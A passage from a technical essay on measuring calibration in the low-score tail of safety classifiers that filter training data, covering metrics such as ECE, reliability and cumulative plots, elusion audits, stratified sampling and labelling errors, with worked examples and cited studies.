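|average of h × g × (y − s)| ≤ α × τ.

Here h is 1 for documents in the group and 0 for others, g is 1 for scores in the range and 0 for others, y is the label, and s is the score. The developer chooses the tolerance α, and τ sets the scale.

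The choice of the scale τ matters greatly for low scores. A common choice is τ = 1. For the Thai documents, the left side is 0.1 × 0.0081, or 0.00081, so a ninefold error passes with a tolerance of 0.001. Tax and colleagues instead set τ to the square root of the average of h × s × (1 − s), which is about 0.01 here. This lowers the limit from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the left side for the Thai documents is about 80 times that.

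MCGrad is Meta's method for multicalibration. The developer lists relevant features, such as language or country, without defining the groups. The method then trains a series of small decision trees on these features and the current score, with each tree correcting errors left by the previous ones. It adds the corrections to the log-odds and repeats with the new scores. It stops when another round doesn't lower the log loss on separate validation data.

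Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. On another platform, it lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and the average calibration gap for 86%. The area under the ROC curve also rose for 80% of them, which a single increasing correction applied to all items could not have achieved. Some models got worse, mostly because engineers had specified the training or test data incorrectly. Tax and colleagues did not test the method on text or images, and in their public datasets at least 11% of items were positive.

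In MCGrad, a tree may isolate a group of low-scoring items that happens to contain no positives. The method can then lower the log loss by pushing their scores towards zero. Requiring a minimum number of items per group does not prevent this, so MCGrad requires the sum of s × (1 − s) over the group to be at least 20, where s is an item's score. For low scores, this sum is nearly the number of positives that the scores predict. A group therefore needs about 2,000 items if they each score 0.01, and about 200,000 if they each score 0.0001.

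Rare languages will often have too few predicted harmful documents to get their own correction. If a developer has 50,000 labelled Thai documents that score about 0.0001, the scores predict only about five harmful ones, so these documents must share a correction with others. The rule also relies on the scores being roughly right. If balanced training has made them ten times too high, a group with 20 predicted harmful documents has about two.

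## Reliability diagrams for the low tail

A reliability diagram plots how often items turn out to be harmful against the scores they received. It is the standard way to check calibration, but it usually has ten equal-width bins, so nearly everything a data filter keeps is represented by a single dot.

### One dot for 99% of the documents

To draw the diagram, a developer labels a random sample of documents and sorts them by score into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Each bin gets one dot, plotted with the bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its documents that are harmful on the vertical axis. If the classifier is calibrated, the dots lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

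Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, give the usual formula:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b/n) × |harmful share in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of documents in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose a classifier scores 99,000 of 100,000 labelled documents below 0.1. Their average score is 0.0005, but 495 of them are harmful, a rate of 0.005, so the scores are on average ten times too low. Yet the bin adds only 0.99 × 0.0045, or about 0.0045, to the ECE. On a diagram 10 centimetres high, its dot would be less than half a millimetre above the diagonal. The best-calibrated guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* had an average gap about twenty times as large. If one document in 1,000 were harmful, a classifier that scored every document 0 would have an even lower ECE of 0.001, equal to the base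 rate.

ECE gives the low tail little weight because it measures error by subtraction. Matsubara and colleagues compare a prediction of 0.49 for a true rate of 0.50 with a prediction of 0.0001 for a true rate of 0.01. The second is wrong by a factor of 100, but its gap of 0.0099 is slightly smaller than the first one's 0.01. Some versions of ECE give the low tail even less weight. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) weights each bin by its width instead of its number of documents, so the lowest bin in the example would add only 0.00045.

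Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half the documents in a bin score 0.0001 and the other half 0.0009, but their true rates of harm are reversed. The average score and the harmful share are both 0.0005, so the bin looks calibrated even though the lower-scoring half is more often harmful.

The horizontal position of a dot can also mislead. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each dot at the bin's average score, because some diagrams use the centre of the bin instead. The centre of the lowest bin is 0.05. If the average score in that bin is 0.0005 and the dot's height is 0.005, plotting the dot at the centre makes the scores look ten times too high, when they are ten times too low.

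Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, with about ten new ones a year, but binned ECE remains the most popular. Changing the bins alone doesn't solve the problem. Liu measured the same classifiers with four ways of binning, all of which average the plain differences between predicted and observed rates, and the ECE ranged only from 0.031 to 0.039.

### Stretching the axis

A better diagram has logarithmic axes and one bin for each factor of ten (0.01 to 0.1, 0.001 to 0.01 and so on). A tenfold error then moves a dot the same distance from the diagonal at every score. Log-odds axes look almost the same below 0.01, and they spread out the scores close to 1.

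On log-odds axes, the shape of the line can suggest why the scores are miscalibrated. If balanced training data made all the odds ten times too high, the dots lie on a line parallel to the diagonal and 2.3 units below it. If the classifier's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, the line is half as steep as the diagonal and crosses it at a score of 0.5. If labelling errors or unrecognized kinds of harm keep the observed frequencies from falling below some level, the line flattens towards the left.

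Bins with no harmful documents cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, because their harmful fraction is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Omitting them would hide the bins that look safest, so the diagram should show an upper limit on the fraction for each one.

Another option is to put the same number of documents in every bin, which places most of the bins where most of the documents are. But these bins are not equally informative. If the scores are right, 5,000 documents scoring 0.01 contain about 50 harmful ones, while 5,000 scoring 0.0001 contain an average of 0.5.

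Smoothing replaces the bins with weighted averages over documents with similar scores. In *Smooth ECE* (2024), Błasiok and Nakkiran set the smoothing width equal to the resulting calibration error, so users don't have to choose it. In the example above, the width would be about 0.0045, nine times the average score and wide enough to blur together documents scoring 0.0001 and 0.001. A fixed width can blur scores even more. A diagram in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1, ten times the width of the region below 0.01.

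Błasiok and Nakkiran also extend their method to distances in log-odds, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths on that scale too. This keeps low scores of different magnitudes from being blended together. But if the measure then subtracts scores from frequencies, a score of 0.0005 where the frequency is 0.005 counts as an error of only 0.0045, even though it is off by a factor of ten.

### Observed and expected harm

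The ratio of observed to expected harmful documents in a bin works better than the difference. The expected number is the sum of the bin's scores. The ratio is 1 for a calibrated bin and 10 for the lowest bin in the example (495 observed, 49.5 expected).

The ratio needs an interval, because low-tail bins often contain only a few harmful documents. The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact for such counts. Its upper limit is the highest rate of harm that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower. Its lower limit is the lowest rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. One harmful document among 10,000 gives an interval from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. If there are none among n documents, the upper limit is about 3.7/n.

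Matsubara and colleagues use such tests to define test-based calibration error (TCE), the percentage of scores that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their bin. In the example, the labels are compatible only with rates between about 0.0046 and 0.0055, so nearly all of the 99,000 low scores would fail the test and TCE would be close to 99%.

This measure has two weaknesses in the low tail. It compares every score with the frequency in the whole bin, so in a wide bin, scores of 0.0001 and 0.002 can both fail even if they are correct. It also depends on the number of labels, so a tenfold error can pass when there are few labels and a trivial error can fail when there are millions. The ratio and its interval show the size of the error and its uncertainty.

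### Adding up the differences

Cumulative difference plots, which *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) proposes, need no bins at all. The developer sorts the documents from the lowest score to the highest and computes

C_k = (1/n) × sum of (y_j − s_j) over the k lowest-scoring documents,

where y_j is 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a harmless one, and s_j is its score. The plot shows C_k against k/n. For a calibrated classifier, the line stays close to zero. Where it climbs, the scores are too low, and its slope over any stretch is the average error there.

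In the example, the line climbs to 0.0045 over the first 99% of the plot. This is the same small number as before, but now there is a natural scale for judging it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that if the scores were right, the height at document k would have a standard deviation of

√(sum of s_j(1 − s_j) over the k documents) / n.

The standard deviation here is about 0.00007, so the line is 63 standard deviations above zero. The low tail (scores below 0.01) also takes up 99% of the horizontal axis, compared with 1% on an ordinary reliability diagram.

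To summarize the plot, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues divide the line's greatest distance from zero by the standard deviation for the full sample. For a calibrated classifier and a large sample, this ratio averages about 1.25. High-scoring documents can hide miscalibration in the low tail, because each adds much more noise than a low-scoring one. If the 1,000 documents above 0.1 had correct scores, evenly distributed between 0.1 and 1, they would lower the ratio from 63 to about 29. It is therefore better to compute the ratio separately for the low tail.

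*Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) tests cumulative plots at the high end of the scale, on an image classifier's confidence in 1.28 million answers. The cumulative plot showed that answers with confidence of at least 0.97, a third of the total, were well calibrated. Reliability diagrams did not show this clearly, and those with 1,000 bins were full of random variation.

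The slopes still reflect differences rather than ratios, however. If documents scoring 0.00001 are harmful at a rate of 0.0001, the line rises 50 times more slowly than in the example and looks flat beside it. A developer who cares about such scores has to zoom in or use the ratio.

### Letting the labels choose the bins

The choice of bins can drastically change a reliability diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, whose diagrams look very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. The paper proposes the CORP diagram, in which the labels determine the bins. It plots the result of isotonic regression, which developers also use for recalibration, against the original scores.

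The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm works from the lowest score up, merging neighbouring blocks whenever the lower-scoring one has a larger share of harmful documents. Suppose twelve documents, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means harmful. A real low tail would contain far fewer harmful documents, but the steps are the same.

| Documents read | Blocks and their harmful shares | Reason |
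|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: 100% | Document 1 is harmful |
| 1–3 | 1–3: 1/3 | Documents 2 and 3 are harmless, so they join document 1 |
| 1–6 | 1–3: 1/3; 4–6: 1/3 | Document 4 starts a new block, and 5 and 6 join it |
| 1–7 | 1–7: 2/7 | Document 7 lowers the new block to 1/4, below the first block, so the two merge |
| 1–8 | 1–8: 1/4 | Document 8 is harmless and joins the block |
| 1–12 | 1–8: 1/4; 9–10: 1/2; 11–12: 100% | Document 10 joins document 9, while 11 and 12 contradict nothing |

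The finished diagram is flat across the first eight documents, so these labels show no increase in harm with the score there, but that may only be because there are so few labels. If document 1 were harmless, the algorithm would give documents 1 to 3 a share of 0 and documents 4 to 8 a share of 1/5, and the diagram would show a step.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that a flat block can also hide a reversal, because isotonic regression turns reversals into horizontal segments.

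Simulation can help show whether a flat first block arises because the lowest scores are uninformative about order or because there are too few labels. To show how much a diagram varies by chance, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan assume the scores are correct probabilities, draw new labels from them many times, and shade the range that 90% of the resulting diagrams cover. A developer can use the same simulated labels to check how often a calibrated classifier would produce a flat first block at least as long as the observed one. If that happens often, the flat block is weak evidence that the classifier's lowest scores lack order.

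Another method can detect reversals directly. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) combines Clopper–Pearson limits for many runs of neighbouring predictions into one band. If the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, the lower edge of the band should stay below the upper edge. If the edges cross, some predictions are in the wrong order.

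They used a million US births to test three models that predict low birth weight. In one, which treated the week of pregnancy as a continuous variable, the edges crossed for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%. A version that grouped the weeks into four categories showed no reversal, and its predictions of 5% corresponded to true rates between 4.6% and 6.7%. The lowest predictions of a real model can therefore be in the wrong order, at least when the model has the wrong form.

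Finding such a reversal takes many labels. In a simulation with a mild reversal, the method detected it 16% of the time with 16,384 observations and 89% of the time with 32,768. The simulated observations covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and reversals among rare events would be harder to find. For the birth data, the method used a grid of thousandths, which is too coarse to distinguish a score of 0.0001 from 0.0009.

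### Brier score and log score

The Brier score and the log score are both common measures of overall accuracy, but the log score is much more sensitive to errors in the low tail. The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², the squared difference between score and label. The log score is the log loss from training, here computed on test data. If all 99,000 low-scoring documents in the example scored 0.0005, correcting them to 0.005 would improve their Brier score by only 0.4%, but their log score by 18%.

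Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain the difference between the Brier score and the log score in terms of thresholds. Both average the loss from wrong decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score gives equal weight to equal steps in the threshold, so thresholds below 0.01 get 1% of the total weight. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). This gives equal weight to equal steps in log-odds, so the range from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as the range from 0.001 to 0.01.

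This sensitivity can be a drawback. If even one event occurs after being forecast with probability 0, the log score for the full set of forecasts is infinite. This happened to the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts, even though they were well calibrated overall and had a better Brier score than a competitor with a finite log score. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that, under the log score, "wrongly describing something extremely improbable as having zero probability" is unforgivable.

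For safety classifiers, the objection is strongest when labels are unreliable. If a labeller wrongly marks a harmless document with a score of 0.0000001 as harmful, that document adds as much to the total log loss as about 400 average documents in the example. But a filter that relies on very low scores needs a measure that detects errors in them, which the Brier score barely does. A developer with a fixed threshold can avoid choosing between the two measures by computing the loss from wrong decisions at that threshold alone. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues recommend plotting this loss for every threshold in a Murphy diagram.

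### What weather forecasters mean by tail calibration

The term "tail calibration" already has a formal meaning in forecasting, but it refers to extreme values of a quantity such as rainfall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, consider forecasts that give a probability for every possible amount. For a high threshold t, their definition has two parts. The first concerns how often rainfall exceeds t:

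share of days with rainfall above t / average forecast probability of rainfall above t → 1 as t rises.

The other part concerns severity. On days when rainfall exceeds t, the excess has to follow the forecast distribution. For example, a tenth of the excesses should fall within the top tenth of their forecast distributions.

The low tail of a safety classifier consists of small probabilities of a yes-or-no event, so severity has no counterpart there. The frequency condition still applies, as the ratio of observed to expected harm. Forecasters average over all their forecasts, while a check of the low tail includes only documents with low scores. Allen and colleagues also warn that the difference between two tail probabilities can shrink to zero even when the tails are very different. ECE is insensitive to low scores for the same reason.

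No proper scoring rule (a penalty that is lowest on average for the true forecast) can reliably distinguish a correct distribution of rainfall from one with the wrong extremes. This limitation does not apply to a yes-or-no event, which has only one probability to get right. Any wrong probability, however small, gets a worse average log score than the true one. The practical obstacle is getting enough labels to detect the difference.

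*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed-threshold version of the definition to UK wind speeds. Three types of model, from simple formulas to neural networks, gave miscalibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Penalizing tail errors during training improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. Recalibrating a safety classifier could involve a similar trade-off if the correction is as simple as a single temperature.

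### Reading a tail diagram

A table can contain all the information that a good diagram of the low tail needs. In this invented example, a developer has labelled 70,000 documents, chosen at random within each band of scores.

| Score band | Documents | Expected harmful | Observed harmful | Observed share | Observed / expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 28 | 1 in 36 | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) |
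| 0.001 to 0.01 | 5,000 | 15 | 14 | 1 in 357 | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 20,000 | 6 | 12 | 1 in 1,667 | 2.0 (1.03 to 3.5) |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 40,000 | 1.2 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 17 (10 to 26) |
| Below 0.00001 | 4,000 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0 to 307) |

In the top band, the observed number of harmful documents is close to the expected number, and the interval rules out errors much larger than a third in either direction. The second band's count is also consistent with its scores, though those scores could be up to twice as high as they should be. The share of harmful documents drops tenfold from the top band to the second, so in these two bands the scores work both as a ranking and as probabilities.

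The third band contains twice as many harmful documents as expected. The interval for this ratio only just excludes 1, so this is weak evidence that the scores are too low. The order still holds, because harm is clearly rarer in this band than in the one above.

The fourth band is clearly miscalibrated, with at least ten times as much harm as the scores imply. Its average score is a tenth of the third band's, but the harmful share barely falls, from one in 1,667 to one in 2,000. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A CORP diagram of the five bands would still show a small step here, because the algorithm merges adjacent bands only when the higher-scoring one has a lower harmful share.

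None of the 4,000 documents sampled from the bottom band were harmful, but this is weak evidence that the band is perfectly safe. The result is compatible with a harmful rate as high as one in 1,084. If the true rate were one in 2,000, as in the band above, a sample of this size would still contain no harmful documents about 14% of the time.

The ECE over these five bands is only 0.0004, even though one band is wrong by a factor of 17. The easiest next step is to reread the 20 documents labelled harmful in the fourth band, since a few labelling errors among 40,000 documents could explain much of the excess. If half of the 20 were harmless, the ratio would fall to about 8, with an interval from 4 to 15, and the scores would still be too low.

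## Sampling and labelling what falls below the threshold

To find out how much harmful material a filter has kept, its developer has to label documents from the kept pile. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the removed pile cannot replace these, because they would be the same whether the kept documents were all harmless or all harmful.

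### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the kept documents is harmful and the developer labels n of them at random. The chance that none of the n is harmful is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than 3.7/n, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval.

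| Random labels, none harmful | Upper limit on the elusion rate | Harmful documents this allows among 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 |

At one minute per document, 300,000 labels take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

Even a good filter can easily fail such an audit. If one in 100,000 kept documents is harmful, a sample of 300,000 contains three harmful documents on average, and 95% of audits find at least one. A developer has a good chance (74%) of finding none only if the true rate is about one in a million. Estimating the rate takes even more labels than showing that it is below a limit. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 harmful documents in the sample, which means labelling ten million documents if the rate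 is one in 100,000.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of labels that applies even to audits that choose each document based on the labels so far. Suppose an audit of 400 million documents must pass a clean pile at least 95% of the time and a pile with 4,000 harmful documents at most 5% of the time. On a clean pile, it needs at least 90,000 labels on average, almost a third of what the rule of three requires. The proof allows the harmful documents to be anywhere, including among the lowest scores, so fewer labels can be enough only under some assumption about where the harmful documents are.

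A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the removed pile contains 400,000 harmful documents and the kept pile could contain up to 400,000 more, recall could be as low as 50%. Estimating recall requires labels from both piles, though the removed pile usually needs far fewer because harm is more common there.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In electronic discovery, one party searches its files for relevant documents, and lawyers then routinely read a random sample of what the search left out. Philip Favro, the special master (a court-appointed official) in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, calls this standard practice in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023).

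The usual sample has about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, the sample size that gives a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that one judge ordered a sample of this size even though the defendants objected to the cost.

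The 2% is a share of the whole pile, not of the relevant documents in it, so it means little when relevant documents are rare. Grossman and Cormack imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably nobody would say yes, which would show only that fewer than 57,000 Canadians received one. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

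In the O2COOL case, for example, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed another search term combining "neck" and "fan" with two surnames. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

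A random sample of 2,397 would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time, so missing them doesn't suggest a fault in the sampling, only that the sample was too small. The two relevant documents found in the sample are compatible with anything from about 60 to 1,800 in the whole pile.

Favro's stronger objection was that Deal Genius had diluted the pile by exporting two people's complete mailboxes, including emails from outside the relevant period. The same can happen with a data filter. Adding 400 million bus timetables to a kept set of 400 million documents would halve its elusion rate without removing anything harmful.

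Practitioners disagree about how much to rely on the elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* favours it when relevant documents are rare, because estimating recall from a random sample then takes too many labels. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read.

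Grossman and Cormack propose a combined sample of this kind, with 400 documents that reviewers marked as relevant, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An expert labels them all in random order without knowing which group each came from, because knowing would influence the labels. Anyone auditing a data filter should hide the scores from the labellers for the same reason.

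Another mistake is to keep adjusting the search until a sample looks good. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that stopping a review the first time its estimated recall reaches the target leaves true recall below the target on average. In the paper's simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall averages about 45%.

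A developer who tries one threshold after another until a sample comes back clean has a similar problem. Suppose ten thresholds each have an elusion rate of one in 1,000, and the developer tests each with 3,000 new labels. There is a 40% chance that at least one sample comes back clean. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari solve this by choosing the ten thresholds in advance and dividing the 5% risk of error among them. Each threshold then needs about 5,300 labels instead of 3,000.

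### Sampling by score band

If the scores rank documents at least roughly correctly, a developer can learn more from each label by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the kept documents into score bands and samples each band separately. The table shows an invented example with 400 million kept documents, 21,100 of them harmful.

| Band | Documents | Rate of harm | Harmful documents | Share of labels, proportional | Share of labels, Neyman |
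|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 300 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 75% | 25% |
| Middle | 80 million | 1 in 100,000 | 800 | 20% | 21% |
| Just below the threshold | 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% | 53% |

Proportional sampling gives each band labels according to its size. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of labels, by making each band's share proportional to

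N × √(p(1 − p)),

where N is the number of documents in the band and p is its rate of harm. The square root measures how much a yes-or-no label varies within the band. For the three bands, the formula gives about 300,000, 253,000 and 632,000, which leads to the percentages in the table.

To estimate the total, the developer multiplies each band's observed rate by the band's size and adds up the results:

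estimated harmful documents = sum over bands of N × k/n,

where n is the number of labels in the band and k is the number of harmful documents among them. Suppose the developer labels 25,300 documents in the lowest band, 21,300 in the middle one and 53,400 in the top one, and finds 0, 0 and 55 harmful ones. The estimate is 20 million × 55/53,400, or about 20,600. Without the weighting, 55 harmful documents in 100,000 labels would suggest 220,000 in the pile, about ten times too many.

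With 100,000 labels, the standard error of the estimate is about 3,700 documents under Neyman allocation and 9,200 under proportional sampling. Proportional sampling would need about 600,000 labels to be equally precise.

These gains depend on guessing the rates of harm before the audit. If the guesses come from the classifier's scores, the audit assumes part of what it is supposed to test. The method is still correct on average, but a single audit can be far off. Suppose the classifier fails to recognize one kind of harm, and the lowest band actually contains 15,000 harmful documents, or one in 20,000. The 25,300 labels in that band then include 1.3 harmful documents on average, but none in 28% of audits. Those audits put the total at about 20,800, when it is 35,800. In the other audits, each harmful document found in the lowest band adds 11,900 to the estimate.

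If none of 25,300 labelled documents from the lowest band is harmful, the band could still contain up to about 35,500 harmful documents. Proportional sampling would assign 75,000 labels to the band, and finding no harmful documents among those would lower the limit to 12,000. A reasonable compromise is to distribute half of the labels proportionally and half by Neyman's formula.

Stratified samples can also test whether lower scores mean less harm, but this takes far more labels at the bottom of the scale. To show that harm is rarer in the lowest band than in the middle one, a developer would need to label about a million documents from each, and would find about one harmful document in the lowest band and ten in the middle one. Comparing the middle band with the top one takes only about 10,000 labels from each.

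### Importance sampling and a second classifier

Importance sampling gives each document its own chance of selection instead of grouping documents into bands. A harmful document that had a one in 5,000 chance of selection counts as 5,000 harmful documents in the estimate. Sampling is most efficient when each document's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of harm, much as in Neyman's formula. A document with a one in 1,000 probability of harm should therefore be about 32 times as likely to be sampled as one with a probability of one in a million.

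Using the classifier's scores as sampling probabilities is risky. Documents with extremely low scores would almost never be sampled, and a harmful one that was sampled would dominate the estimate. To limit this, the developer can draw half of the sample uniformly at random. With 100,000 labels and 400 million documents, no sampled document then represents more than 8,000 documents in the estimate.

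If the classifier scores some harmful documents as low as it scores bus timetables, its scores can't help find them, but a second classifier with different training might. Suppose the second classifier flags 1% of the lowest band, and this 1% contains half of the band's 15,000 harmful documents. A sample of 2,000 flagged documents would include five harmful ones on average, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of 2,000 from the whole band. The extra search term in the O2COOL case worked the same way.

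Harmful documents among the flagged ones show that the filter missed at least some harm. Setting an upper limit on how much it missed still requires a sample of the 297 million documents that neither classifier flagged. Enrichment also fails if both classifiers miss the same kinds of harm, which is likely if they learned from the same labels.

Anthropic has used a second model to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. *Clio* (2024) describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated a random sample of users' conversations from 1 to 5 for concerning behaviour. Anthropic then compared the average rating in each cluster of conversations with the share that its safety classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to harm that the classifiers might have missed. This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct. It also uses averages, so a few missed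 conversations in an otherwise harmless cluster would be hard to notice.

### Labelling errors

In an audit, as in training data, harmless documents mislabelled as harmful can outnumber the documents that are harmful. If the elusion rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 documents contains 0.3 harmful documents on average. If labellers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless documents as harmful, the same sample also produces about 15 false positives. Scaling up the audit's result would then give an estimate of about two million harmful documents in a kept set of 400 million, when the true number is 40,000.

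Subtracting the expected 15 false positives doesn't solve the problem, because their number typically varies by about four from one sample to the next. Even 300,000 labels would produce about 1,500 false positives, give or take 39, compared with 30 harmful documents. The developer would also have to know the labellers' error rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

It is much more effective to have a second labeller reread every document that the first called harmful. This takes only 15 extra labels and, if both labellers have the same error rate and make independent mistakes, leaves fewer than 0.1 of the 15 false positives on average. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a page about pesticide poisoning could mislead both labellers. An expert should therefore make the final decision. Requiring two labellers to agree also misses some harmful documents. If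 each independently recognizes 80% of them, both recognize only 64%.

Rereading the positives won't find harmful documents that the first labeller called harmless. Grossman and Cormack cite a study of legal review in which human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of the relevant documents, with an average of 59%. If labellers recognize only half of the harmful documents, finding none in a sample of 3,000 limits the elusion rate to 0.2% rather than 0.1%. A developer can check what share labellers recognize by mixing documents already known to be harmful into the sample.

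Language models could make 300,000 labels affordable, but they miss problems too. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes training data for medical language models, compares two models with a clinician on 60 items. Each model caught three of the six factual errors that the clinician flagged and two of the four unsafe recommendations. These counts are too small to estimate detection rates precisely, since catching two out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

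*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that a language model judging the quality of short generated texts agreed with human reviewers on about 80% of accept-or-reject decisions, after about 50 revisions of its instructions. Rerunning the same instructions could change Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by about 0.13. Judging quality is a different task from spotting harm, but even a labeller that is wrong only 1% of the time cannot measure a rate of one in 10,000 by itself.

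A language model is more useful for a first pass, after which people check every document it labels harmful and a random sample of those it labels harmless. The model should also be independent of the classifier. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, trained its biothreat classifier partly on web documents that a language model had labelled. If the same model were used to audit the filter, it would probably repeat some of the mistakes the classifier had learned from it.

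### Two published audits

In *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) set thresholds for removing toxic questions from a dataset of about 146,000 questions about news articles, some written by people and most by a language model. They scored the questions with Perspective API in six categories, such as insults and threats. In each category, they started at the highest scores and worked down in bands 0.05 wide, with two annotators judging 50 questions from each band. They stopped when two bands in a row were less than 30% toxic, and removed the questions in the higher of those two bands and all bands above it.

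The thresholds ranged from 0.55 for severe toxicity to 0.90 for threats, and the team annotated more than 5,500 examples to set them. The filter removed 0.57% of the questions. The search did not need calibrated scores, but it provided no information about low scores because its rule excluded scores below 0.5.

Liška and colleagues then checked a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated that 0.5% of the questions the filter had kept were toxic, or about 730 (95% interval roughly 230 to 1,700). The filter had removed only about 840 questions, some of them harmless. If the estimate is right, the filter caught at most about half of the toxic questions.

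However, 0.5% of 1,000 is only five questions. If annotators wrongly labelled one in every 200 harmless questions as toxic, they would report about five toxic questions in a sample that had none. News about crime makes such mistakes more likely. Liška and colleagues also acknowledge that their small group of annotators may have lacked some of the cultural context.

The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covered only the documents that its developers treated as harmful, those scoring 3 or more out of 5. Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, rated samples of these documents again. It gave a lower score to 85% of the documents that the classifier had scored 3 and to 98% of those scored 4. It raised only three of 1,000 documents from a 3 or 4 to a 5.

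This shows that the classifier rarely underestimates the severity of documents it has already flagged. But as the paper points out, the audit doesn't measure how much harmful text scored below 3. About 95% of the documents scored below 3, or roughly 475 million out of 500 million. If a random sample of 3,000 of these had contained nothing harmful, and the labels were right, the estimated upper limit on missed harmful documents would have been about 475,000.

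## Evidence from deployed moderation classifiers

Anyone with access to a deployed moderation classifier can compare its scores with people's judgements of the same text. Researchers have done this most with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data. The API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026.

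The studies show that comments with higher Perspective scores are toxic more often, and that the scores usually overstate how often. The studies show very little about scores below 0.01.

### Two descriptions of the same scores

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used Perspective to score 100,000 sentences from the web. They write that isotonic regression calibrates the model's output, so "we can meaningfully interpret the score as a probability of toxicity". Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, citing technical documentation in which Jigsaw says it normalizes them against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic.

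Both descriptions can be true, because scores are always calibrated for a particular collection. If Jigsaw fits an isotonic regression to a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, the scores are probabilities for that dataset, so 30% of its comments that score 0.3 are toxic. In a collection where 10% of comments are toxic, the base-rate correction divides the odds by nine. A comment scoring 0.9 then has a 50% chance of being toxic, one scoring 0.5 has a 10% chance, and one scoring 0.01 has a chance of about one in 890.

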